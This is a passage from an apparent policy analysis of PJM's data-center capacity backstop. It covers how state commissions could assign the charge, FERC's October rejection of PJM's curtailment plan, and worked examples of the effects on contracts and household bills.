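To fill this gap, a commission could order a distributor to assign the backstop obligation to particular large loads. The commission would have to choose how to measure each customer's share. Suppose a distributor has a 500 MW obligation and two new data centers, A and B. A has a contract for 600 MW, and B has a contract for 400 MW but uses only 200 MW. The table uses a top-up of $230 per MW-day.

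| Basis for dividing the cost | A pays per year | B pays per year |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted demand | $25.2 million | $16.8 million |
| Measured demand | $31.5 million | $10.5 million |

Measured demand is easier to verify, and PJM already uses it for ordinary capacity charges. But billing by measured demand shifts $6.3 million of B's cost to A, even though A did what it told the utility it would do. Billing by contracted demand keeps each company responsible for its own forecast. It works best with an exit fee and collateral, since otherwise B could cancel its contract and leave A with the whole $42 million.

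A customer's 14-year agreement signed in January 2027 would end in 2041, two years before the backstop contracts do. Virginia's minimum charges continue for as long as a customer stays, but after 2041 the customer could leave without an exit fee. A commission could cover the remaining two years by extending the backstop part of the contract to May 2043.

### Competing suppliers and utility-owned plants

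In Virginia, West Virginia and Kentucky, most utilities own power plants and wires and sell power to their customers. PJM usually bills the utility as the load-serving entity, and the utility bills the data center. The state commission sets all of the utility's rates and can assign the backstop charge to one class of customers.

Even there, the details of a rate can let a customer avoid the charge. Some of Dominion's data centers pay PJM market prices for generation instead of a rate based on the cost of Dominion's own supply. A rate tied only to the market price might not include the backstop top-up. The Virginia State Corporation Commission kept these market rates but told Dominion to limit how many customers use them.

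Ohio, Pennsylvania, Maryland, New Jersey and Illinois let customers choose their electricity supplier, which sets its price by contract, so a state commission can't simply order the supplier to charge a data center more. But once the distributor has assigned an obligation to the data center, PJM bills the data center's supplier, which has a strong incentive to pass on the cost. If an old fixed-price contract prevents this, the supplier absorbs the cost and households are still protected from it.

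Alternatively, the wires company can collect the charge, whichever supplier the customer chooses. Utilities call this a nonbypassable charge. It lets the state put a minimum payment and an exit fee in the same agreement that connects the data center to the grid. However, PJM or the state would need a way to credit the money to suppliers. Virginia has used a similar approach for generation. Some large Dominion customers can buy from a competing supplier, and new ones that do will still owe the minimum generation charge. The commission reasoned that Dominion has to plan and build plants years before it knows which customers will leave.

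Households that never choose a supplier receive default service, for which utilities often buy power through auctions. New Jersey holds one auction for households and small businesses and another for large customers, which helps separate their capacity costs. If a state puts both groups in the same auction, suppliers may include the backstop cost of data centers in the price that households pay. Even the possibility of a charge could lead suppliers to bid higher, so states have reason to decide which customers will pay before they hold auctions for 2028/2029.

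### Virginia's dispute over capacity

Early in 2026, Virginia legislators considered a bill that would have made Dominion ask its regulators to charge GS-5 customers for all the capacity it buys, on balance, from PJM's auctions. It also covered the cost of financing new distribution equipment for large customers until the equipment was in use. State Senator Louise Lucas asked the commission's staff how the two changes would affect bills. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Response to Senator Lucas Letter* (2026) gave these estimates for 2027:

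| Customer | Change in the monthly bill |
|---|---|
| Typical household (1,000 kWh) | −$5.52 |
| Small businesses | −3.4% |
| Other business classes | −2.9% to −3.7% |
| GS-5 customers | +15.8% |

Local governments and their agencies would have saved about $19 million that year. The estimates cover ordinary capacity, so any backstop charge would be extra. They don't separate the effects of capacity and distribution financing, but they show that a state can shift a lot of money between customers with a single decision about rate classes.

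Governor Abigail Spanberger removed the requirement with an amendment that the legislature accepted, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Governor Signs Dominion-Backed Bills. All Eyes on Regulators Now*. The law instead directs the commission to take "all steps necessary" to keep households from paying the generation and distribution costs of serving data centers. That goal is broader than the original bill's, but the law leaves the method to regulators, who had previously rejected charging data centers for capacity in this way.

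In summer 2026, Virginia's commission ordered Dominion to develop an upfront charge for the substations and lines that connect a data center to the main transmission system. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group, had criticized the commission for leaving out such a charge when it created GS-5. The charge would equal the cost of the connection minus the transmission revenue Dominion expects from the customer, according to TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links*. If a connection cost $60 million and Dominion expected $45 million in revenue, the data center would pay $15 million in advance. The commission has not decided who pays for upgrades that serve the wider grid.

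Dominion's current base rates run through 2027, and backstop charges would begin in June 2028. The commission's next regular review of those rates, in 2027, is therefore the natural time to decide who pays the backstop charges.

### The main data center states compared

Other states have concentrated on wires as well. The table compares the measures with the clearest terms.

| State | Measure | Customers covered | Contract length | Minimum payment | Capacity charges |
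|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Dominion's GS-5 class, from January 2027 | 25 MW and 75% load factor | 14 years | 85% for wires, 60% for generation | Outside the minimum |
| Ohio | AEP Ohio's data center tariff, approved July 2025 | Data centers above 25 MW | 12 years, including a 4-year ramp-up | 85% | Not covered |
| Pennsylvania | Model tariff, proposed by regulators in November 2025 | 50 MW at one site, or 100 MW combined | Depends on the utility | Depends on the utility | Mainly about wires |
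| Maryland | 2025 law requiring utilities to file tariffs by September 2026 | 100 MW and 80% load factor | Left to the tariffs | Left to the tariffs | Mainly about wires |

AEP Ohio, which serves the Columbus area, owns no power plants, so customers get their capacity through a supplier. Its tariff guarantees payment for the grid the utility builds. Developers also seem to have dropped many speculative projects once the tariff required them to commit money. AEP Ohio said data center requests fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW after the tariff took effect.

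Pennsylvania's model tariff is guidance, so a data center's terms depend on its utility. Maryland's law requires investor-owned utilities to propose a tariff but lets the utilities and the commission work out the details.

At the start of 2026, neither New Jersey nor Illinois had a statewide tariff as detailed as Virginia's. ComEd, in northern Illinois, has relied on individual agreements in which large customers guarantee a certain amount of transmission revenue. These agreements protect other customers from paying for unused lines but do not cover capacity.

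The lack of a capacity rule matters less in states with retail competition. Large customers there often pay for ordinary capacity according to their own peak demand, so suppliers already know how to bill them for it. Those states still need an order that assigns the backstop obligation to particular customers, and protection in case those customers leave.

### Data, borders and deadlines

A commission also needs to know which customers caused the charge. In June, industrial customers and consumer advocates from Pennsylvania and Illinois asked PJM for customer-level data and clearer invoices. Bruce (2026) proposed in *Positioning States for Success in Retail Cost Allocation* that distributors and load-serving entities report each large customer's location, contract, expected growth and financial commitments. PJM would then show backstop costs on a separate line of its invoices, with a subaccount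 for each large customer and any exemption it had earned.

Without this, a supplier that serves three data centers and receives a single $20 million bill cannot tell how much each one owes, and neither can the commission. The request has a precedent, since PJM collects similar details from companies that manage demand response. But Bruce acknowledged that retail customers would ultimately pay for the changes.

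The Large Load Registry should supply some of this data, but its 50 MW threshold does not match state rules. A 30 MW data center in Virginia could belong to GS-5 without appearing in the registry as a new large load. A 60 MW data center in Maryland could appear in the registry but fall below the state's 100 MW threshold for large loads. If PJM counts that data center as growth, other customers may have to pay its share.

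Assigning costs is also harder when a utility zone crosses state borders. The PJM Legislators Collaborative (2026) noted that the Allegheny Power zone covers parts of Pennsylvania, West Virginia, Maryland and Virginia, and asked PJM to separate costs by state. Suppose such a zone owes $40 million, of which data centers in Maryland account for $30 million. Maryland can assign costs only to customers within its own borders. Unless PJM splits the bill by state first, customers in the other three states could pay for Maryland's growth, or Maryland customers could pay for theirs.

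OPSI, the organization of PJM states' utility commissions, wanted time to align state rules with the backstop, and the delay to March 2027 provides some. Commissions can finish after bidding opens, but if PJM keeps the July deadline for buyers' collateral, suppliers will need to know by about March 2028 which customers they must cover. Dominion's last rate review took about eight months, so a commission that started in late 2027 might not finish in time.

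### Do special rates discriminate?

Data center companies object that special rates treat them differently from other customers with the same needs. A utility generally can't charge similar customers different prices without a good reason. A 50 MW steel mill may need the same substation and capacity as a 50 MW data center, so the companies argue that the data center shouldn't be the only one that has to sign a 12-year contract. They made this argument in Ohio, where AEP Ohio's tariff applies only to data centers.

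Virginia's class is easier to defend because it depends on size and load factor, not on what the customer uses the power for. States Newsroom's *New proposal from grid operator PJM would require data centers to bring* (2026) described the class as mostly for data centers and major manufacturers. The commission called it a reasonable classification based on what customers cost to serve and how they use power.

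The usual reply to the companies is that customers should pay the costs they cause, and a study of Dominion's costs in 2024 supports this reply. Dominion earned a 6.28% return on serving the customers who will make up GS-5, compared with 20.75% on the remaining customers in their old class. For transmission, the returns were 3.01% and 22.41%. A lower return means that customers pay less relative to the costs the study assigns to them. The results depend on how the study divides shared costs, and the commission has told Dominion to develop other methods. Still, the results are evidence against the claim that data centers were already paying more than their share.

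Long contracts and collateral address a separate risk, that a utility builds equipment for a large customer that then leaves. A utility can expect new small businesses to replace those that close each year, but it may find no other user for a substation built for a single 300 MW customer. A steel mill poses the same risk, so this reasoning supports applying these terms to all very large customers, not just data centers.

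Causation is harder to establish for capacity. On a hot afternoon, a megawatt used by an old factory strains the grid as much as one used by a new data center, and closing the factory would reduce PJM's shortfall by the same amount, so one could say that all customers cause the shortage. Plant retirements and slow grid connections also contributed. WHRO (2026) reported that the Data Center Coalition asked Virginia legislators to order a study of how much of PJM's capacity costs data centers cause. The request was fair because the original bill would have charged GS-5 for Dominion's entire net purchase before anyone had shown that data centers caused all of it.

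The backstop charge is easier to justify. PJM is making this extra purchase mainly because of data center growth, and it would divide the cost according to growth. Existing customers would still pay for ordinary capacity. The summer 2026 cutoff is the hardest part to justify, because it treats otherwise identical data centers differently.

Some opponents worry more about competition between states. An electricians' union representative told Virginia legislators that higher costs could drive new data centers elsewhere. Amazon opposed mandatory direct charges in the state's transmission case, according to TechInformed. A state that wants data centers could offer them a discount by spreading the backstop charge across all customers. *What PJM States Can Do to Ensure Affordable, Reliable Electricity*, a paper by the clean energy research group RMI, recommends that states agree on common principles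 for their tariffs, which would make it harder for developers to play one state against another. PJM's formula gives states a reason to agree, since a zone that attracts more data centers before the cutoff also gets a larger bill. Where a zone lies within one state, that state's households would pay for the discount.

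## How data centers can avoid the charge

The Statement of Principles would exempt data centers from the charge if they secure new capacity or agree to be cut off in shortages. PJM's backstop plan accounts for both, but mainly by buying less capacity for the whole region. Whether the data center itself pays less depends on its distributor and its state. In October, FERC also rejected the rules that would have left data centers worse off if they did neither.

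### How PJM matches buyers with developers

PJM's consultant, Charles River Associates, runs a matching process for data centers that want their own supply. Charles River Associates' *PJM Reliability Backstop RFI Summary* (2026) counted 47 large-load projects from 21 organizations in the spring, averaging about 850 MW each. Together they total roughly 40 GW, almost six times the July shortfall, though none of these companies had committed to anything. The companies said they were ready to start talks for 91% of the projects. About 42% preferred contracts of ten years or more, and most of the rest were flexible.

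The consultant issued a formal request on 9 June 2026, with responses due on 21 July. Developers, plant owners, data center companies, utilities and large factories could respond. Each respondent filled in a standard form giving the project's location, size, timing, preferred contract length and credit rating.

Charles River Associates' *PJM Reliability Backstop Bilateral Matchmaking Process Overview* (2026) describes three stages:

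1. The consultant rules out pairs that cannot work because of location, timing or minimum size.
2. It scores the remaining pairs on how likely they are to sign, based on megawatts, credit and commercial terms.
3. It gives each buyer a shortlist of developers and arranges a first meeting.

After that, the two sides negotiate on their own, and neither has to sign. One plant can serve several data centers, and one data center can buy from several plants. Any unmatched megawatts go back into the pool for another round. PJM expected the first matches in August and further rounds for six to nine months, so the process should end in early or mid-2027.

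The consultant, Charles River Associates, favors pairing buyers with sellers in the same zone or nearby, but its *PJM Reliability Backstop Procurement Bilateral Request for Proposal (RFP)* (2026) allows later matches anywhere in PJM if the buyer only wants to meet its capacity requirement. A data center in Virginia could then contract with a plant in Illinois, which would help with the regional shortfall but wouldn't relieve any bottleneck in the lines between them.

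Developers can take part in the matching process and also bid in the backstop auction, but they cannot withdraw a bid to sign a private deal. Otherwise, a developer could use PJM's offer as a fallback while looking for a better price. A developer can return to the matching process if PJM rejects its project, but a selected project leaves the process permanently.

Data centers therefore have a deadline for signing private contracts. Some of the most advanced projects will be unavailable to them from 1 March 2027, when bidding opens, until PJM finishes its selection on 28 April. In the July plan, PJM adjusted its purchase target during the bidding period to account for private contracts. If it does the same in 2027, contracts signed after 28 March will not reduce the purchase.

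PJM does not appear to have announced any contract from the matching process by early December 2026. The investment newsletter *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026) reports that Google and Constellation made a private deal in early October that added 890 MW of new nuclear supply, but it does not link the deal to the matching process. If all 890 MW counts as new capacity in PJM, the deal is larger than the 630 MW that Jefferies thinks PJM may have left to buy.

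### What a contract does to the bill

A signed contract for new supply reduces the regional target, as does a plant that a company builds for itself. But PJM set each zone's share by its forecast growth, and its July summary does not describe a matching reduction in that share. The opt-out for municipal utilities, which PJM later dropped, would have reduced both the target and the zone's share.

The zone in the earlier example has 3,000 MW of new large loads and pays for 30% of a 6,831 MW purchase. If one of its data centers, with 500 MW of demand, contracts for 500 MW of new accredited capacity, PJM buys 500 MW less and the zone's yearly bill falls from $172 million to $159 million. The other zones get 70% of the total saving, although they did nothing to reduce the purchase.

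The distributor must then decide what the data center owes. If it assigns the data center no obligation, the zone's other large loads pay about $64,000 per megawatt instead of $57,000. If it divides the bill among all the zone's large loads, the data center pays about $27 million a year toward the backstop on top of the cost of its own contract. The Statement's exemption therefore depends on the state's rules, and a company would be wise to get a ruling from the state commission before it signs its contract.

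### What counts as bringing your own capacity

In March 2026 the Data Center Coalition's *Draft Problem / Opportunity Statement*, co-sponsored by Amazon, Google, Meta and others, said that PJM had no clear rules for data centers that bring their own generation. PJM had not specified what counted as new generation, what kind of contract was needed, or how much accredited capacity would offset a given demand. It also had no method for checking supply against demand when a data center takes several years to reach its full load.

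PJM answered most of these questions in August with a set of rules called Bring Your Own New Capacity. The plant did not have to be on the data center's site, and one data center could combine several resources as long as nobody counted the same megawatt twice. According to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*, the owner generally had to offer the capacity into PJM's auctions for ten consecutive delivery years and accept the resulting price.

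A data center could meet the requirement in full and still leave the region short of capacity. In July, Conboy wrote that the new supply must fully cover the new load in installed megawatts. A 500 MW data center would thus need 500 MW of plant, which at the fleet average counts as about 390 MW of accredited capacity. But adding 500 MW to the forecast peak raises PJM's reliability requirement by about 470 MW. The region would therefore be about 80 MW short, or 160 MW short if the data center relied on batteries with a 62% rating.

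FERC rejected these rules in October along with the curtailment plan. The backstop's deduction for private contracts remains because it is part of a separate filing, and FERC did not include it in the hearing. A contract can therefore still reduce the backstop purchase, but PJM has no approved general rule on what a data center gains by bringing capacity after the auction.

### Connecting the new plant

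A private contract is of little use if the power plant cannot connect to the grid. In June 2026, FERC approved a temporary fast track for connecting plants. PJM began taking applications on 31 July and can accept up to ten projects a year in 2026 and 2027. Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation* (2026) reports that each project must provide at least 250 MW of accredited capacity, have the support of a state siting authority, and be able to open within three years. PJM expects to offer the projects connection agreements in about ten months.

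If PJM fills all 20 places, the track will bring in at least 5,000 MW, nearly three quarters of the July shortfall. The size requirement favors large gas plants, because a battery with a 62% rating would need about 400 MW of installed capacity to qualify. A project that applied on the first day would probably get its connection agreement around the end of May 2027, a month after PJM chooses the backstop winners. A data center that wanted its contract to count would therefore have to sign before the plant had permission to connect.

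Everyone else uses the ordinary process, which PJM has redesigned to take one to two years. Its first round has 715 projects with 201.5 GW of installed capacity, about half of it gas. Troutman Energy Report says that PJM removed a 750 MW project proposed by the nuclear company Oklo from the round in August because its application was deficient, and that FERC denied Oklo's complaint in September. A data center relying on that project would have needed another supplier.

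### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Seven technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March, agreeing to do voluntarily what the Statement would encourage with a charge. The White House expanded the pledge in July, when the American Public Power Association and a group of publicly owned utilities, most of them outside PJM, also signed.

Signing the pledge does not exempt a company from the backstop charge, because PJM looks for a contract or a plant. The pledge's definition of acceptable supply also seems broader than PJM's, because it includes power from "new or otherwise additive power plants". A company might argue that paying to keep an old nuclear plant open is additive. But PJM excludes delayed retirements from the backstop, so that company could fulfill the pledge and still owe the charge.

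The pledge still matters to large companies that care about their relations with the White House and local communities. It has less influence on a developer that builds data centers to rent out and never signed the pledge.

### PJM's plan to cut unsupplied data centers first

Under the Statement, a data center could avoid the charge by agreeing to be curtailable. PJM's Interim Resource Adequacy Service, filed with FERC on 13 August, would have made curtailment automatic for new large loads without enough supply, whether or not they agreed.

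The service applied to customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW that began operating after 1 June 2027. Under some arrangements, PJM counted affiliated facilities within a mile of each other as one site, so that a developer could not avoid the service by splitting a campus into 40 MW buildings. Only demand not matched by qualifying capacity could be cut, so a 1,000 MW data center with 700 MW of qualifying new capacity would have had 300 MW exposed. Capacity from the backstop auction also counted, so a data center that paid the charge would have gained some protection from cuts.

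PJM (2026) presented this as a way for data centers to connect without waiting for new plants, provided they reduced their demand or switched to backup generators in limited circumstances. PJM would first have used all available generation, called on customers who cut demand in response to prices, and curtailed some trades with neighboring grids. It would then have cut the uncovered large loads, before calling on customers it pays in advance to reduce demand in emergencies. Ordinary households would have lost power only if these steps and several others had all failed.

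PJM would have told each zone how much to cut, in proportion to the zone's uncovered new load. Suppose PJM needed to cut 600 MW across two zones, with 1,500 MW of uncovered load in zone A and 500 MW in zone B. Zone A would have had to cut 450 MW and zone B 150 MW. Electric distributors, not PJM, would have carried out the cuts, and the states would have helped decide which customers to cut. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) notes that data centers could have met the order with backup generators and kept their computers running.

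PJM also offered to pay for verified cuts. The maximum rate was half the penalty that power plants owe for failing to perform in an emergency, and a data center could waive payment. States would have decided which retail customers funded the payments. Compensation might have made the plan easier to defend as fair, though it seems odd to pay data centers for a risk they accepted to connect early.

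The filing's second part may have mattered more for bills. Starting with the 2029/2030 auction, PJM would have left new large loads out of the demand it buys capacity for until they had their own new supply in the auction or a share of the backstop capacity. PJM (2026) confirmed this exclusion on 1 September in a letter to Maryland's consumer advocate. The change would have spared households higher capacity prices caused by data centers without supply.

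### Why FERC rejected it

FERC's October order raised two objections: some of the terms appeared to be outside its jurisdiction, and others might be unreasonable or unduly discriminatory.

PJM had tried to avoid the first problem by letting states and distributors choose whose power to cut. But it would still have required distributors to offer some retail customers less reliable service, run a compensation program for them, and cut their power before other customers'. Those look much more like decisions about retail service, which states regulate, than about wholesale sales or transmission.

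The plan also raises a discrimination problem. Two identical 200 MW data centers, one opening in May 2027 and the other in July, would put the same strain on the grid during a heat wave, but only the second could have its power cut first. PJM could reply that new customers knew the terms when they chose to connect. That argument is reasonable for an interim rule, but weaker for a data center that had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its site when PJM filed the plan.

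The decision leaves the issue "largely in the hands of states", according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). PJM's plan to leave uncovered loads out of future auctions depended on the rejected rules, so it was presumably blocked too. That would explain why consumer advocates asked PJM in November to remove data centers from the forecast before the December auction.

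### The forms of curtailment that remain

PJM's July plan still reduces the backstop target for large loads that commit to "demand-side participation". This is the closest remaining provision to the Statement's curtailment exemption. It has the same weakness as the deduction for private contracts, because the distributor decides whether a data center that makes this commitment pays less.

A flexible data center might gain more by selling its flexibility in the auction than by using it to avoid the charge. At the 92% rating for demand response in 2027/2028, a site that can cut 100 MW could offer 92 MW. At $400 per MW-day, it would earn about $13.4 million a year, while avoiding a charge of $57,000 per megawatt would save it $5.7 million. But it would have to be available for up to 15 years and would face penalties if it failed to respond. PJM would presumably not let it both sell those megawatts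 and deduct them from the target.

Data centers that share a site with a power plant have another option, a non-firm transmission service that FERC ordered PJM to create in December 2025. It is available only when the lines have room and there is no emergency. The law firm BCLP explains that this service carries no charge for generation capacity, because PJM does not have to plan supply for customers who use it. The data center needs separate metering and equipment that limits how much power it takes from the grid. In June 2026 FERC required PJM to revise its rules further, according to Troutman Energy Report (2026). For a company that can build beside a plant and run on its own power during emergencies, this is probably a more dependable exemption than anything in the backstop plan.

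States can also create their own curtailable rates, which could offer a data center a cheaper or earlier connection if it lets the distributor cut its power before other customers'. The data center would avoid the backstop charge only if the state also told the distributor to assign it no obligation.

A data center may have to run its backup generators even if it never agreed to do so. PJM has asked the Department of Energy for emergency authority to order large loads to run their backup generators as a last resort before cutting off firm customers. The request is separate from the rejected service and would not reduce what a data center pays.

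### PJM's November connection proposal

In November PJM proposed to study new large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). The proposal was in response to a June order from FERC (2026) to justify or change its rules for connecting large loads. The order cited concerns that grid operators were not connecting these customers efficiently.

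Data centers and power plants now go through separate applications. In a joint review, PJM could see that a 500 MW data center and a 500 MW plant on the same part of the grid offset each other and need fewer new lines than either would alone. PJM could also answer both companies at about the same time. Without a joint review, a data center may commit to a plant and then learn that the plant will connect two years after the data center does.

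FERC has not approved the proposal, and even if it does, a one-year review could hardly produce results before the backstop auction. The proposal therefore matters mainly for contracts signed after 2027. It also does not replace the curtailment rule, because a study of whether the wires can serve a data center does not determine who loses power when there are too few power plants.

### Contracting, paying or waiting

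FERC's October decision has weakened the case for contracting. The table compares the options for a 500 MW data center. It assumes that the annual auction price stays at $325 per MW-day, that large loads pay the whole backstop charge, and that the distributor exempts a data center with its own supply. The contract price is $555 for 470 MW of accredited capacity, which is enough to meet the increase in PJM's requirement.

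| Choice | In a shortage, under PJM's August plan | In a shortage, under current rules | Yearly cost above ordinary capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract for new supply | Treated like existing customers | Treated like existing customers | $39 million |
| Pay the backstop charge | Protected as far as backstop capacity covers it | Treated like existing customers | $29 million |
| Wait until PJM has counted growth | Cut first | Treated like existing customers | $0 |

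In the earlier example, paying the charge would cost less than contracting at the same price because PJM would buy only 6,831 MW for about 10,000 MW of growth. A data center would pay for about two thirds of a megawatt of backstop capacity for each megawatt of new demand. Contracting would save money only if the developer charged less than about $490. If lower forecasts cut the purchase to 630 MW and growth to 3,400 MW, the data center's charge would fall to about $8 million a year, and contracting would save money only below about $370.

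Delaying the service agreement is even cheaper. Under the October formula, distributors report firm growth shortly before bidding opens, so a company that signs in April 2027 instead of February could keep its project out of the count even if the project opens in 2028. Its state could still assign it part of the zone's obligation, but PJM would not have bought any capacity for it. In August, PJM planned to deter such delays by cutting these customers' power first, but it now has no approved way to deter them.

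A company that waits risks paying higher prices later, because the price collar expires after 2029/2030. If the annual price then rose to $555, the data center would pay about $39 million a year more for ordinary capacity, the same as the premium on the contract it declined. A long contract protects against that increase and can also fix the price of energy. Companies that signed the pledge, or that expect their state to require a contract, have another reason to agree to one.

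Gayed treats the Google deal as evidence that private contracts can add supply without a mandate. But Google and Constellation made the deal three days before FERC's decision, when a data center without its own supply still risked being cut off first. The next few months will be a better test, because a company can now decline to contract and still get the same service as its neighbors. A state that wants more contracts could reserve normal service for data centers that bring new supply.

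## Differences from the annual capacity auction and effects on bills

The backstop auction differs from PJM's annual auction in almost every term.

| | Annual capacity auction | Backstop auction |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Meet the region's reliability requirement for one delivery year | Cover the gap that the annual auction left |
| Eligible sellers | Existing and new capacity; most existing plants must offer | New capacity that can open by 1 June 2032 |
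| Commitment length | One year | Up to 15 years, ending in May 2043 |
| Pricing rule | Every seller gets the same price | Each seller gets its own bid |
| Price limit | $325 per MW-day in July 2026 | $555 per MW-day, on the average of accepted bids |
| Penalty for delay | 1.2 times the market price for missing capacity | 20% of the contract price, plus the annual auction's penalty on any capacity sold there |
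| Who pays | All load-serving entities in the auction, by share of peak demand | Load-serving entities in zones where large loads are growing |

Backstop winners also sell their capacity in the annual auction, so customers pay for the same plant through two charges, the ordinary capacity charge and a backstop charge that covers the top-up.

### What the backstop would cost

If PJM buys the full 6,831 MW at an average of $555, the contracts will be worth about $1.38 billion a year. The table divides that sum between the two charges, assuming the annual price stays at $325. It also gives the figures for 630 MW, the low end of what Jefferies thinks PJM may buy now that utilities have lowered their forecasts.

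| Yearly amount | 6,831 MW | 630 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Total value of the contracts | $1.38 billion | $128 million |
| Paid through ordinary capacity charges | $810 million | $75 million |
| Paid through the backstop charge | $573 million | $53 million |

Over 15 years, the backstop charge would total about $8.6 billion for the larger purchase and $0.8 billion for the smaller one. The actual totals should be lower, because $555 is the most PJM will pay on average and some plants will not open until 2032. At an average bid of $450, the larger purchase would cost $312 million a year above the market price instead of $573 million.

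The annual price matters even more. If it fell to $175, the yearly backstop charge on 6,831 MW would rise to $947 million, and if it rose to $700, the plants would pay back $362 million.

Maryland's consumer advocate warned that the backstop could expose customers to as much as $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*). If that figure covers Maryland alone, it is about 6.5% of the $8.6 billion.

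Data centers would share the $810 million with other customers. When supply is short, the annual auction buys the new plants' capacity in addition to all other capacity offered, and load-serving entities pay for it according to their customers' peak demand. So even if every state assigned the whole backstop charge to data centers, that charge would cover only 41% of the contract price, and all customers would share the rest. They would get a more reliable grid in return, but this falls far short of the administration's promise that residents would not pay "a dime".

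### What data centers already add to bills

Data centers have a much larger effect on bills through the annual auction. Joseph Bowring, the president of PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of the July auction's $16.4 billion cost to them, or 38%. For the last four annual auctions, he attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total to them, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). These estimates include data centers that are already running and those in the forecast.

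Most of this effect comes from the single price. Suppose that without data centers PJM would have bought 126,000 MW at $220, for $10.1 billion. With them, it bought 138,318 MW at $325. These invented starting figures reproduce the monitor's $6.3 billion, which then has two parts:

- $1.5 billion for the additional 12,318 MW
- $4.8 billion because the price of the other 126,000 MW rose by $105

The next table shows these numbers applied to a household that draws 3 kilowatts when demand on the grid peaks. The last two rows are based on the assumption that PJM buys 6,831 MW at $555.

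| Household cost | Per year |
|---|---|
| Ordinary capacity at $325 | $335 |
| Part of that due to data centers raising the price | $108 |
| Added ordinary charge for the backstop plants' capacity | $17 |
| Backstop charge, if all customers in the 30% zone share it | $26 |

A state can spare the household the $26 by assigning the backstop charge to data centers. The household would still pay the $108, because it buys its ordinary capacity at the same price as a data center does. The two backstop rows total $43, well under half of what data centers already cost this household in the example.

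Businesses also face higher capacity charges. Peter Cavan of Unison Energy estimated that the monthly charge for a 10 MW industrial customer would rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to roughly $70,000 in 2028, Utility Dive reported. Plant closures and changes in accreditation contributed to that rise, along with data centers.

The price cap lowers the monitor's estimate. Without the collar, the July auction would have cost $29.7 billion, and data centers would account for almost $20 billion of that if the price without them were still $220.

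Like the $16.4 billion total, the monitor's figure overstates the cost to customers whose suppliers own plants or have contracts. The method would also attribute billions of dollars to any other large group of customers, such as factories. It measures how much the price depends on data centers, which is useful for judging a policy but does not determine what data centers owe.

Bowring argues that under PJM's current rules, technology companies cannot keep their promise to protect other customers, even if they want to. He told Utility Dive that "there's only one way" to do it, "and that is to run a separate auction".

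### Taking new data centers out of the annual auction

In its June plan, Monitoring Analytics, Bowring's firm, proposed keeping data centers already running on 1 June 2026 in the annual auctions for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030, along with homes and other businesses. PJM would remove all other data center demand from the forecast. A newer data center would need to sign a 15-year contract with a new plant or bid for one in a separate auction. If it did neither, PJM could cut its power in a shortage.

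The separate auction would work differently from PJM's backstop. Every data center with expected demand of at least 5 MW would bid for a specific amount of capacity, including its share of the region's reserve, so PJM would not need a forecast. If supply ran short, the capacity would go to the highest bidders. All plants would receive the same price. An algorithm would then match plants with data centers in the same area, and each pair would sign a contract. If either side failed, the other would have no claim on anyone else.

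These contracts would guarantee the plant's total earnings from capacity and energy, based on the full cost of a new gas turbine. If energy profits fell, the data center company would pay more for capacity. That might make plants easier to finance than PJM's contract would, but the company may not want that risk.

Once a plant and a data center had a contract, both would enter the annual auction. A data center with 500 MW of demand would bring a plant with enough accredited capacity to cover that demand and the reserve, so supply and demand would rise together and the price for everyone else would barely change. PJM's design also brings new plants into the annual auction, but it counts firm data centers in the demand forecast even if they have not arranged any supply.

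The idea has wide support among politicians and consumer groups. Hester (2026), a Maryland state senator writing for legislators from 11 states and Washington, D.C., asked PJM to remove all large loads immediately and keep them out until they bring their own new capacity. As part of what they called a package, the legislators also asked PJM to cut power first to large loads without their own new capacity and to stop buying capacity for those loads on other customers' behalf.

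Charkoudian (2026), a Maryland delegate representing a caucus of environmental legislators, proposed that new large loads receive energy but no capacity until they bring supply. But she worried that these customers would run diesel generators in neighborhoods where the air is already polluted. The Natural Resources Defense Council and Governor Moore also want data centers out of the annual auction.

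PJM had planned to exclude new large loads without supply from the 2029/2030 auction, but it withdrew the idea after FERC rejected its curtailment plan, according to Liu (2026) in *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*.

Customers' savings would depend on how much demand PJM removes. The next table uses the July auction's demand curve, with straight lines between the points PJM publishes. It assumes sellers offer the same capacity as before and ignores local bottlenecks.

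| New data center demand removed | Supply as a share of the requirement | Price per MW-day | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | $325 (cap) | $0 |
| 6,000 MW | 99.1% | $325 (cap) | $0 |
| 10,000 MW | 101.9% | $253 | $3.6 billion |
| 15,000 MW | 105.5% | $175 (floor) | $7.6 billion |

Removing the first 6,000 MW of demand would save nothing, because supply was so short in July that the price would still have reached the cap. Beyond about 9,000 MW, the savings grow quickly. In April PJM forecast 14,900 MW of large-load growth by 2029, so removing all of it could plausibly save customers billions of dollars a year. In March, the Joint Consumer Advocates complained that PJM had not made clear whether removing new data centers would lower wholesale costs.

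PJM's board objects that removing the demand could leave the region with less capacity and weaken reliability. In the table, PJM buys the same 138,318 MW in every case, so the immediate loss might be small. But some old plants might close if the price fell from $325 to $175, and fewer customers might offer demand response.

The objection is more serious if the data centers open anyway, because their 10,000 MW of demand would still be on the grid on a hot afternoon even if the forecast left it out. The monitor and the legislators both propose cutting power first to data centers without their own supply, but FERC has rejected PJM's rule for doing so. Until PJM or the states have a workable replacement, removing data centers from the auction would lower bills partly by hiding a shortage that still affects all customers.

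The board also says that assigning wholesale costs to data centers is generally a matter for state regulators. That is true of charges a state can divide among customers, such as the backstop charge, but a state cannot give its households a lower price in PJM's auction. It could make data centers compensate other customers for the price increase, but it would first have to estimate what the price would have been without the data centers.

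### $0 offers and the price other plants receive

Backstop winners must offer their capacity at $0, which moves PJM further down its demand curve and lowers the price paid to all sellers.

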